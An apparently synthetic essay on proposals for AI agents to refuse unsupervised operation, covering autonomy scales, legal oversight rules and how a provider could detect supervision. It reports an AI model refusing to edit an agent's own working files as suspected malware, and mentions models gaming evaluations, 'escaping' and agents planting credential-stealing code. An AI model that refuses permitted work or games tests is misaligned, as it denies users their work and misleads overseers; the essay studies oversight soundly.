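# Building AI models that refuse to operate autonomously

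## The idea and what it would have to achieve

Autonomy refusal is a proposed safety behaviour in which an AI model, or the servers that run it, would stop once no person is supervising what the model does, even if the task is harmless. It is one of a wider set of proposals to restrict AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through a long series of actions, until researchers understand how the models inside them work. Most of these proposals rely on law, liability or control of computing hardware, whereas autonomy refusal would build part of the restriction into the product.

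### How an agent runs

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to find out why a test fails and to fix the fault. The *model* is a large neural network that can only take in text and produce text. The *scaffold* (or harness) is ordinary software that runs around the model, often on the programmer's own machine. It sends the model the goal and a list of tools for reading files, editing files and running commands. The model outputs a *tool call*, a short structured request, in this case to run the test suite. The request is only text, so the scaffold runs the tests, adds the error message to the record of the session and sends the record back. The model then outputs a tool call to read the file named in the error message, and the scaffold opens the file and sends back its contents. After perhaps thirty rounds the tests pass, the model writes a closing message with no tool call, and the loop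 ends.

The loop is part of the scaffold, and a simple scaffold is a short program. The same model can therefore run as a chatbot or as an unattended agent. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, concede that even the AI without goals that they want to build could be turned into an agent. A user could write a program that repeatedly asks it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carries out the answers and reports the results back to it.

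A scaffold can pause before each command until the programmer approves it, an arrangement known as a human in the loop. The programmer can also turn off this approval step and leave the model running unattended, and the model may receive the same text either way.

When a company keeps a model on its own servers, each request from the scaffold passes through a *serving stack*, which is everything the company runs between the request and the reply: accounts, filters, usage limits, logs and the model itself. Some developers instead release models with *open weights*, meaning that anyone can download the parameters. Anyone with the hardware can then run the model on their own serving stack and alter its parameters.

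In this setting, a *refusal* is a reply that declines where the next tool call would have come. In a chat, a person reads the refusal and can argue, but in an agent loop it goes to a piece of software. *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark that sets research tasks for AI agents, reports that in April 2026 Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's newest flagship model, occasionally mistook the agent's own working files for untrusted third-party code and declined to edit them until someone had checked them for malware. Those runs typically ended with no edits and an empty results folder. The refusals were errors about content and had nothing to do with supervision, but they still stopped the work. The benchmark's builders responded by adding a general preamble to the prompt, intended to prevent such refusals in any model.

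### Why restrict autonomy until the internals make sense

The case for restriction starts from how little anyone can learn by inspecting a trained model. An automated training process sets the hundreds of billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could escape human control. It says researchers can sometimes find and activate features inside a model that are associated with certain inputs or outputs, but calls the rest "effectively opaque to human observers". According to the paper, no one can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice, or how it would act in a situation unlike its training.

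A developer who cannot inspect a model's workings can still test its behaviour, but the tests have become less dependable. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. The remaining check is supervision during use, in which someone watches the model's steps and can reject any of them. An agent that runs unattended lacks this check too, which is why calls for a limit focus on autonomy.

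Bengio and colleagues also argue that almost any goal gives a capable system some reason to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help it achieve the goal. A small error in stating the goal also matters more as planning ability grows, since a better planner will find the gap between its instructions and what people meant. They do not claim to know how likely a catastrophe is. They base their case on the precautionary principle that people should proceed only with great caution when the harm could be extreme and its probability is unknown.

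None of this shows that a supervisor would catch the problem. The argument for keeping a person in the loop depends on that person paying attention, and a tired programmer who approves commands she does not understand adds little protection.

The word "until" is also imprecise. Keep the Future Human, the website of an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, says that systems combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy "must not be built until we can guarantee they are secure". In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre explains that a guarantee means a number for the probability of some event and a reason to believe that number. He hopes to provide this partly through mathematical proof, which today works for quite short programs and simple properties. Scher and colleagues would look for a field of alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people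 intend) that has been solving problems for years, and they expect the wait could last decades. Both conditions differ somewhat from understanding a model's internals, and both are far enough off that a refusal built for this purpose would have to hold through many generations of models.

### Who asks for what

None of the three best-developed proposals asks for autonomy refusal outright. Each leaves a gap that something like it might fill.

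*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023, revised March 2025) argues that the gravest risk comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The chapter *How to not build AGI* proposes hard caps on computation, starting at 10^27 total operations behind any model's output and 10^20 operations per second while it runs. It also proposes strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for developers and operators of systems with all three properties. A system that lacks one of them could qualify for a safe harbour, and Aguirre's examples include a highly capable, general model that is "passive" and largely incapable of independent action.

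A developer who wanted that safe harbour for a powerful general model would have to show that the model is passive, yet any customer with a scaffold can turn such a model into an agent. One way to show passivity would be to build a model that reliably stops when unsupervised. Aguirre emphasizes hardware more. He describes chips that run only a licensed amount of computation and then need new permission, so whoever issues the licences can turn a model off by withholding the next one. If a person had to grant each renewal, this would limit unattended sessions. But the chip counts operations, and an hour of closely supervised work can use as many as an hour of unattended work.

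Bengio and colleagues want to build AI that is not an agent. They break agency into three "pillars": affordances (the range of actions open to a system), goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and intelligence. They argue that removing any one of these should eliminate most of the risk of losing control. Their "Scientist AI" has no goals, and its only output is the probability that a given answer to a question is true. In case a user wraps it in a scaffold that makes it act as an agent, they propose a guardrail, a second copy of the system that estimates the probability of harm from an answer and withholds the answer above some threshold. Because the guardrail blocks answers only for their risk of harm, it would allow a harmless step whether or not anyone was watching, so it is not autonomy refusal. They also say that technical measures will not be enough without legislation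 and treaties. They briefly mention an idea similar to autonomy refusal, which is to let an AI plan only over a short horizon.

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would act earlier, on training and research. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24, and restrict research that makes general models more capable. Current applications would stay available. Scher and colleagues assume that the halt comes before anyone has trained a dangerous system. If someone has already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, they write, controls must cover its use as well as its training, and those controls would be more invasive. Autonomy refusal would be one of them. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues address autonomy more directly, arguing that nobody should develop fully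 autonomous agents. The next section discusses their definition.

Legislators in Washington have proposed blunter measures. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence, and he renewed his call for a pause on advanced AI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). House lawmakers introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped. The act would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. A kill switch depends on someone noticing a danger and giving the order, whereas a model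 that refuses autonomy would stop in any session once its supervisor had gone, without an emergency or an order.

### Refusing a task and refusing a mode of use

In the refusals people know from chatbots, the model declines because of what the user wants done, such as making a weapon or committing fraud. The same kind of refusal can work inside an agent loop. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, as agents, and without special safety measures neither refused a single harmful request. The paper's method, MOSAIC, has the model reason about safety as a separate step and makes refusal one of the actions it can choose. With MOSAIC, both models refused over 90 per cent of harmful tasks, while GPT-4o still completed 93 per cent of harmless tasks and GPT-5 completed 99 per cent. Both models are well behind the current frontier, but the result shows that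 an agent can have refusal as an ordinary option at each step without losing much useful work.

An autonomy rule would use the same option on different grounds. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) recounts a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business. Claude spotted demand for speciality drinks, sourced them and adjusted the stock to what employees liked. It also sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who pressed for them, and had lost money by the end of the month. A content rule would allow all of this, because running a shop is legal even when it is run badly. An autonomy rule would have stopped the shop early on unless a person was ready to intervene between decisions. Conversely, an autonomy rule would allow a model to write ransomware if a criminal read and approved every command, and only a content rule would prevent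 it.

Refusing to operate autonomously also requires different evidence from refusing harmful content. A request for ransomware usually contains the grounds for refusing it, though users can disguise them. But the wording of a request may not show whether the programmer is at her desk. Methods that work for refusing harmful content therefore do not simply carry over, however good they become at recognising harmful tasks.

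### Where the limit could sit, and what has to be true

A limit on autonomous use can sit in the model's weights, the provider's serving stack or the customer's software. Training the model to refuse puts the limit in the weights. In the serving stack, a separate rule can block a tool call or end a long session regardless of the model's output. In the customer's software, the scaffold asks for approval before it acts. The limit's location determines who can remove it. Customers can rewrite their own scaffold at will, but the provider controls the weights and the serving stack as long as the model runs only on its servers. If the provider publishes the weights, customers control all three. Aguirre acknowledges in *Engineering the future* that people can, and generally do, strip most safety measures from open models.

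Wherever it sits, the case for autonomy refusal comes down to six premises.

1. **The line can be drawn:** some definition of autonomous operation (provisionally, a series of consequential steps towards a goal with no person able and expected to intervene between them) sorts real uses the same way whoever applies it.
2. **Crossing it can be observed:** the model or the serving stack can tell, from what reaches it, whether a person is supervising.
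3. **The system can be made to stop there:** training, or a rule outside the model, produces a halt at the line and lets supervised work continue.
4. **The stop survives people who want it gone:** it holds when users disguise what they are doing, split a task into innocent-looking pieces or retrain the model.
5. **The cost is bearable:** the legitimate automation that society gives up, together with the supervised work that the rule interrupts by mistake, is worth less than the risk it removes.
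6. **Outsiders can check compliance:** a regulator, or a rival state under a treaty, can establish that the limit is in place and works without taking the developer's word for it.

The premises are in tension because a provider that wants to catch nearly every unattended session must treat unclear cases as unattended, and will then interrupt more people who were watching. If the distinction between attended and unattended sessions is vague, every later measurement is doubtful, since nobody can count a detector's errors without first agreeing on which sessions were unattended.

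How firmly each premise must hold depends on the purpose. A company that only wants to keep ordinary customers from drifting into unattended use could accept a refusal that an expert can defeat, and would not need foreign inspectors to confirm it. A government that wants to keep powerful agents from people determined to get them needs the fourth premise to hold much more firmly, and open weights become its main difficulty. A treaty between states that distrust each other also needs the sixth premise, because each state would have a reason to keep an unrestricted copy.

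## Where human-in-the-loop use ends and autonomous operation begins

The first premise requires a definition of autonomous operation that different people would apply to real cases in the same way. Researchers have not agreed on one, or on what an agent is. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's description depends on whether the model directs its own process and tool use. A coding agent that asks permission before every command fits Anthropic's description well but OpenAI's only loosely.

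Most writers describe autonomy with a scale instead of a single dividing line. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment, and the car industry has its own scale for driverless vehicles. A scale does not determine the level at which a rule should stop the system.

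### Levels based on the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as how far developers have designed an agent to work without its user, and grade it by the user's remaining role. They illustrate all five levels with an agent asked for a research report on generative AI. At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans the work and searches the web while the agent suggests queries and summarises articles when she asks. At level 2 she is a *collaborator*, who divides the tasks with the agent and can take over any of its work. At level 3 she is a *consultant*, who answers the agent's questions and comments on its draft but may have no way to take control directly. At level 4 she is an *approver*. The agent shows her its plan only for information, and comes to her when it needs a password, meets an obstacle it cannot overcome or wants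 a sign-off on a consequential action. At level 5 she is an *observer*, who can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

The boundary between approver (level 4) and observer (level 5) does not reliably separate human-in-the-loop use from autonomous operation, because a level 4 user can choose beforehand which actions need her approval. If she lists only login screens, the agent may work all afternoon without contacting her. Feng and colleagues point out that the two levels can carry similar risks. They give the example of an agent that can earn its own revenue. If a level 4 agent needs only a simple approval from the user to do this, it is about as risky as a level 5 agent that does it alone.

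A further problem is that their definition of "user" includes other AI systems, so a level 2 agent may collaborate closely with its user without any person taking part. The levels therefore measure an agent's independence from whoever made the request, which may differ from its independence from people.

The paper's central claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A highly capable agent still has a low level of autonomy if it has to consult its user before each action. This supports the case for autonomy refusal, because it implies that developers could limit a model's independence without making it worse at its work. But it also implies that the level of autonomy depends on the whole agent, including the scaffold and its settings, which customers can change.

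Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates*, which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent to an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, with an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The outside body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. The developer would need to renew the certificate after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment.

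For the tests, they suggest an *assisted evaluation*. The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, the evaluators class it as level 5. Otherwise they repeat the tasks and let a standby user do more each time, beginning with simple approvals, until the agent succeeds. Its level matches the least help with which it succeeded. This procedure would show how much help an agent needs, but not whether it fell short alone because it refused to continue or because it wasn't capable enough. If it wasn't capable enough, a better model would raise the level without any change in the design. An autonomy refusal has to stop an agent that could have continued, and a certificate based on the success rate alone would not show that it does.

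Other scales draw the line more sharply. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates permission to take part in an action from independence in carrying it out, so an agent can be allowed to help with payments but not to make one alone. Its agents can observe at level A0, propose actions at A1, act after approval at A2, act alone within set bounds at A3 and delegate to other agents at A4. Autonomous operation clearly begins at A3, where agents no longer need approval for each consequential action. However, A2 accepts human approval "or equivalent external confirmation", which could come from another program.

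### The case against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades agents on five levels by how much control the model has over what the program does. At the lowest level, the software only prints the model's output. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a programmer wrote. At the third, it chooses a function to run and the inputs to give it. At the fourth, a "multi-step agent" also decides which step comes next and whether to continue. At the fifth, a "fully autonomous agent" writes new code and runs it.

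Mitchell and colleagues argue that each step up this scale takes control away from people and increases the risks. They examine how rising autonomy affects fourteen values, including accuracy, privacy, security and safety. An inaccurate model at a low level may pick the wrong tool, while at the fourth level one error can lead to others. Up to that level, developers also decide what code the agent can reach, so they can block it from contacting outsiders, for example. An agent that writes its own code can create security breaches that the developers did not foresee. Mitchell and colleagues accept that more autonomy can make an agent more helpful and efficient, but they find no clear benefit in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms. They conclude that developers should build only semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control.

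"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" bases its argument on research papers, product descriptions and news reports, and does not measure how much risk each level of autonomy adds. It also cites a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America and people found the error by comparing separate warning systems. The example supports having a person check a machine's output before a grave decision is made. It is weaker support for drawing the line at machines that write their own code, because the false alarm involved no such machine.

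That line is hard to use in a rule about supervision. Coding agents now routinely write and run code, including agents that wait for a programmer to approve each command. On a literal reading of the scale, all of these are fully autonomous. An agent with a fixed set of tools, including one that sends email, could run unattended for a month and still be at the fourth level. Mitchell and colleagues qualify the definition elsewhere by describing full autonomy as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints", but then whether an agent is fully autonomous depends on what the constraints are.

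In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rate agents separately on autonomy, *efficacy* (how far an agent can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. Their autonomy scale adapts the one used for self-driving cars. At A.2, a person must stay engaged and be ready to take over at any time. At A.3, the system does most tasks alone but needs human input for critical decisions. They put ChatGPT-3.5 at A.2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at A.3 and Waymo's driverless cars at A.4.

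An agent's efficacy depends partly on its environment. In a simulated environment, the operators can often undo what the agent does. In a "mediated" one, the agent can affect the world only through people who interpret its outputs or act on them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system is contained, reliably aligned and limited in its capabilities. Feng and colleagues similarly think a level 5 agent may be justified in a closed environment. Mitchell and colleagues, by contrast, think full autonomy is always too dangerous to build. If full autonomy can be acceptable when an agent has little power to do harm, a rule needs to test both whether a person is in control and what the agent can affect.

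### Measuring autonomy from an agent's code

In *Chilling autonomy*, Cihon (2024) argues that policymakers can already use laws on AI, liability, consumer protection and cybercrime to push developers towards agents that people can oversee. To do this, policymakers would need a way to tell how much oversight a given agent allows. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried to assess this by reading an agent's code without running it.

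AutoGen, an open-source framework for assembling agents, has a setting for human input with three values. The agent asks for input after every step under "always", consults the user about when to end under "terminate", and doesn't wait for anyone once started under "never". Three researchers scored ten applications built on AutoGen on this setting and four other attributes: the actions available, the environment, how the agents interact, and how well a user can monitor them. Seven of the ten received the highest autonomy score for human input, and eight allowed arbitrary code execution.

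The raters agreed fairly well on human input, scoring 0.65 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They scored only 0.30 on available actions, partly because developers can add their own tools or further frameworks. This small pilot suggests that people can agree more easily about a named setting than about what an agent could do.

Even the named setting can be misleading. An agent set to "always" may carry on after a delay if its developer has also given it an automatic reply. A user may talk to one agent while it directs several others that never consult her. Anyone who counts approvals must first decide whether an agent is more autonomous if it seeks approval after trying several search tools or after each mouse click, a question that Cihon and colleagues raise but don't answer.

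### Where the law draws the line

Goldenfein (2026), in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, notes that policymakers often make human oversight a central requirement without being clear what the overseer should achieve. The aim might be to improve a system's performance, preserve human agency or make someone responsible. Three existing rules draw the line between human-in-the-loop use and autonomous operation in different places, depending on the purpose of the oversight.

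Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, such as explicit consent. Taken literally, "solely" would let a company avoid the rule by having an employee sign off on each result. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a woman whom a lender then refused a loan. The agency argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. Article 22 can therefore apply even if a person formally makes the final decision, when the automated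 score largely determines the outcome in practice.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The test is whether a person could step in. The Act's general description of autonomy, quoted by Cihon and colleagues, refers to "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement", which does not specify where human-in-the-loop use ends and autonomous operation begins. Article 14 does not apply yet. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already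 have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by who selects the targets. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition explicitly includes weapons that an operator is watching and can override. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

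These rules would classify the same software differently. Suppose a coding agent runs commands without asking while a programmer watches, ready to stop it. She has the kind of control that Article 14 requires. By analogy with the directive, however, the agent is autonomous, because it selects each command and she can only override it. Article 22 would not apply, because editing code does not normally involve a decision about a person's rights.

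The legal tests also allow more time than a technical rule does. A court can examine a lender's records years later to see how closely it followed the scores. Liability can also be judged years later, and Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) draws on Britain's Automated Vehicles Act to grade agents for liability purposes. A system that refuses to operate autonomously has to do so before the next tool call, using whatever information it has by then.

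### Five criteria and five hard cases

A rule could use any of several simpler tests. The cases below are invented but ordinary, and specific enough that each test gives a definite answer.

- **Nightly summary.** At two in the morning, a scheduled job has a model read the day's email and save a summary in the user's account. She reads it at breakfast.
- **One approval, 400 actions.** A sales manager approves a plan to write to 400 customers. The agent composes the emails and sends them all in four minutes.
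- **Watched auto-approve.** A programmer turns off the approval step and watches the agent for 40 minutes. It takes an action about every fifteen seconds, all inside a project folder whose earlier versions she can restore.
- **AI as the user.** A person starts a planning agent and leaves. Every half-minute the planner tells a second agent what to do next, and the second agent places orders with suppliers that nobody can cancel.
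- **Unread pasting.** A student has a chatbot without tools write commands one at a time. He pastes each into his terminal without reading it and pastes back the result. Some of the commands delete files that have no backup.

The fourth case is becoming more common. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) describes how programmers began in June 2026 to write reusable specifications that start a coding agent, check its results and determine whether it continues. In a public catalogue of fifty, only one relied mainly on a person to check the work. The catalogue shows what many builders regard as good practice, though not how often people use each entry.

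Suppose that use counts as autonomous under the first criterion if more than ten minutes pass without human input, and under the second if one human approval covers more than ten consequential actions. Both thresholds are arbitrary. Use is autonomous under the third criterion if no person set the goal, under the fourth if any action is irreversible, and under the fifth if no person could stop the agent between one action and the next.

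| Case | Time between human inputs | Actions per approval | Who sets the goal | Reversibility | Ability to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly summary | Autonomous | Supervised | Supervised | Supervised | Autonomous |
| One approval, 400 actions | Supervised | Autonomous | Supervised | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Watched auto-approve | Autonomous | Autonomous | Supervised | Supervised | Supervised |
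| AI as the user | Autonomous | Autonomous | Disputed | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Unread pasting | Supervised | Supervised | Supervised | Autonomous | Supervised, in form |

No case gets the same verdict from all five criteria, and no two criteria agree on every case.

Time since the last human input is the easiest to measure, but it is a poor indicator of how much an agent has done. An agent can send 400 emails in four minutes. This measure also makes a programmer who watches closely for 40 minutes without typing appear absent. As models get faster, they will do more work in any fixed interval.

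Counting actions per approval deals with speed, but someone must decide what counts as one action. If the agent writes a script that sends all 400 emails, the scaffold may record a single tool call. The rule would have to count the script's effects, which means working out what the script will do before it runs.

Who set the goal is the least useful criterion for separating these cases. Nearly every agent in use today is working on something that a person asked for, however long ago. Even in the fourth case, someone could argue that the person who started the planner set the goal and the planner only filled in the details. The criterion would clearly cover agents that generate their own goals, an ability that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put at the top of their scale for goal complexity. But a rule that applied only to such agents would allow almost all the unattended use that the proposals aim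 to restrict.

Reversibility affects the stakes of an action, not whether a human controls it. A database administrator who reads a command carefully and then deletes a table has done something irreversible under full human control. Reversibility still helps to decide how much supervision an action needs, since a mistake that someone can undo later is less urgent to catch.

The ability to intervene comes closest to what the case for restriction requires, which is a person who can reject a step. It has two weaknesses. First, nobody can intervene in the nightly case, although there is also hardly anything to prevent. The user who reads the summary at breakfast is reviewing past actions, which *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) distinguishes from controlling a system during operation. Second, people who can intervene may not do so. The student could have stopped the agent at every command.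 Even people who make an effort can miss things. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants tested and inspected an agent's code and still overlooked hidden defects.

### A working definition

The most promising combination counts an action as supervised if a human can intervene, and uses reversibility to decide how many unsupervised actions to tolerate. This takes three steps.

1. An action is **consequential** if it changes something outside a workspace that the user can restore, sends information to anyone except the user, or spends money.
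2. A consequential action is **covered** if a person approved that particular action after the software displayed it. It is also covered if a person was at a live display with a working stop control, and the actions came slowly enough to read.
3. A session becomes **autonomous operation** when its next action would be an uncovered consequential action and either nobody could reverse it, or the agent has already taken *k* uncovered actions since a person last reviewed them and told it to continue.

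The limit *k* and the minimum reading time are policy choices. With *k* set at ten and the reading time at five seconds per action, the definition gives a clear answer in each hard case. The nightly summary is allowed because it has no consequential actions. The sales agent would have to stop before its first email, because the manager approved only a plan and saw none of the emails, which went out one every 0.6 seconds. If the software had shown her all 400 emails and she had approved them, the agent could have sent them. The watched coding agent can continue. The purchasing agent has to stop before its first order, because instructions from the planner do not count as human approval. The student can keep pasting.

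This last result is wrong, and the same weakness affects other cases. Software can record that it displayed an action and that someone pressed a key, but neither event shows that the person read anything. The sales manager could scroll past 400 emails in ten seconds and approve them all. A programmer could leave her desk with the display still on, and her agent's actions would still be covered unless something checked that she was there.

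A more serious error is that an agent could spend a week in a restorable workspace developing an attack program, or training another model, without taking a consequential action until the end. Supporters of a limit who worry about opaque systems making long plans would want to stop the agent much earlier. They could cap unattended computation, but that would also interrupt long test runs and simulations that nobody needs to watch.

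The definition is also too strict in places. An accountant might check a list of suppliers, set a maximum for each payment and have an agent pay 400 invoices overnight. She has exercised control in advance, arguably more than someone who clicks "approve" 400 times, but the agent would have to stop because she did not see the individual payments. Ordinary web searches are also a problem because each one sends the user's words to another company. A usable rule would need exceptions for such cases, and someone would have to decide how broad an approval can be before it no longer counts as supervision.

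## Detecting autonomous use from the provider's side

The second premise is that the model or the serving stack can detect whether a person is supervising. Approvals and stop buttons are on the customer's side, so the provider has to infer supervision from the requests it receives.

### What a request contains

A scaffold reaches a hosted model through the provider's *API* (application programming interface), which customers' software uses to send requests. Several parts of a request give evidence about whether a person is supervising the model, but all of them can be misleading.

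| Part of the request | What it may suggest | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Whether the customer is one person or a company running software | One company account can carry watched and unwatched agents |
| Headers (short labels attached to the request) | Which program is calling | The program writes its own labels |
| System prompt (standing instructions to the model) | Whether the agent should consult anyone | A customer can use the same prompt in both settings |
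| Tool definitions | Whether the agent can act, or can ask a person | A tool for "asking the user" may lead to another program |
| History | Recent corrections or approvals by a person | Another model can write the user's messages |
| Timing | Replies that came too fast for anyone to have typed them | Scaffolds also return tool results at machine speed when someone is watching |

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that a provider cannot see the agent's tools, its surroundings or its actions in the outside world. The provider also cannot see any changes that the customer's software makes to incoming material before passing it on.

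Suppose a sales agent outputs a tool call to email a customer. The scaffold might show the draft to a manager and wait for her approval, or it might send the email without review. It might also be running a test that sends no email. In all three cases, the next request can contain the same line reporting that the email was sent. The provider has to look for clues in the rest of the request, and the company running the agent can make that identical too if it wants to hide the difference.

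### Anthropic's estimate of human involvement

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates human involvement from requests like these. The company drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API. Claude read each one with its context, including the system prompt and the conversation so far, and judged whether a person was involved, whether the agent had safeguards and whether the action was reversible. It also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy.

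By Claude's estimate, 73 per cent of the calls had a human in the loop in some way. About 80 per cent came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval step. Only 0.8 per cent took an irreversible action, such as emailing a customer.

Anthropic treats the 73 per cent as an upper bound. When its researchers checked classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that nobody was involved, but it sometimes reported a person where there was none. A transcript can include text written by a person even when nobody is steering the agent, as when an agent moderates users' messages.

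The estimate can also err in the other direction. Anthropic concedes that an agent that looks autonomous at the API may have human reviewers downstream, where the provider can't see them. If a scaffold holds every tool call for a manager's approval but leaves her approvals out of the history, her agent will look unsupervised. So the 73 per cent is an upper bound only if such hidden reviewers are rare, and Anthropic has no way to count them. "In some way" is also a loose standard, because a person who typed a request an hour ago may count as involved without being able to stop the next action.

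Human involvement was less common on harder tasks. Claude detected human involvement in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67 per cent of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

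Much of the highly autonomous use was mundane. Routine checks on whether a computer system was running properly averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. In the cluster with the highest average risk on Anthropic's list, agents planted hidden code to steal passwords for online services. That cluster averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 6.0 for risk. Anthropic believes many such cases were security tests but couldn't confirm it, because a provider usually can't tell a simulated theft from a real one.

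Although only 0.8 per cent of calls were irreversible, a session of 200 calls would contain between one and two irreversible actions on average. In practice, these actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work. The sample also gives more weight to agents that make many calls, and software engineering accounted for nearly half of it, so the percentages do not describe the typical agent or customer.

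### What the provider's own client reveals

Anthropic had a much better view of its coding agent, Claude Code, because it wrote the program and could follow whole sessions. It measured the length of *turns*, which run from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes at the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes by early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic thinks it may have fallen because the user base doubled and people returned to ordinary work after the holidays.

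Turn length rose smoothly across several model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause and that users were also giving the agent more freedom. But turn length, like any measure of elapsed time, is only a rough guide to autonomy.

Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users can switch this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for those with around ten sessions.

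Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners check each action beforehand, while experienced users watch and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Either way, a provider cannot treat missing approvals as a sign that nobody is there. An interruption is good evidence that a person is present, but more than nine turns in ten have none, so a detector that relied on interruptions would classify most programmers who are paying attention as absent.

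Claude also stopped by itself to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In a sample of its pauses, Claude offered the user a choice between approaches in 35 per cent and sought approval for an action in 11 per cent. When Claude asks a question, the provider can see whether anyone answers, but it still has to work out whether the answer came from a person.

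Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require approval of every action, because this would slow work down without necessarily improving safety. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though its data on interruptions partly support it. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, and the figures have probably changed since then with newer models and users' growing familiarity with agents.

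### Errors over a long session

A detector that is right about most individual calls can still be wrong about most sessions. Suppose it examines each tool call separately, its errors are independent, and a single alarm ends the session. If it wrongly flags 1 per cent of supervised calls, the chance that it stops a supervised session of 200 calls is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87,

or 87 per cent. At one action every fifteen seconds, the pace of the watched coding agent described earlier, 200 calls take 50 minutes. The rule would therefore interrupt most programmers within an hour, although it judges 99 per cent of their calls correctly. To wrongly stop only 5 per cent of such sessions, the detector could flag no more than about one supervised call in 3,900.

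The same arithmetic makes a weak detector look strong against autonomous runs. If it catches only 5 per cent of unsupervised calls, it will flag at least one call in a 200-call run with probability 1 − 0.95^200, which is more than 99.99 per cent.

A provider could do better by waiting for several alarms before it acts. If a supervised session of 200 calls produced two alarms on average and an autonomous one produced ten, stopping each session at its sixth alarm would wrongly stop about 1.6 per cent of supervised sessions and catch about 94 per cent of autonomous ones. These figures are illustrative because no published detector has measured error rates for telling supervised sessions from autonomous ones.

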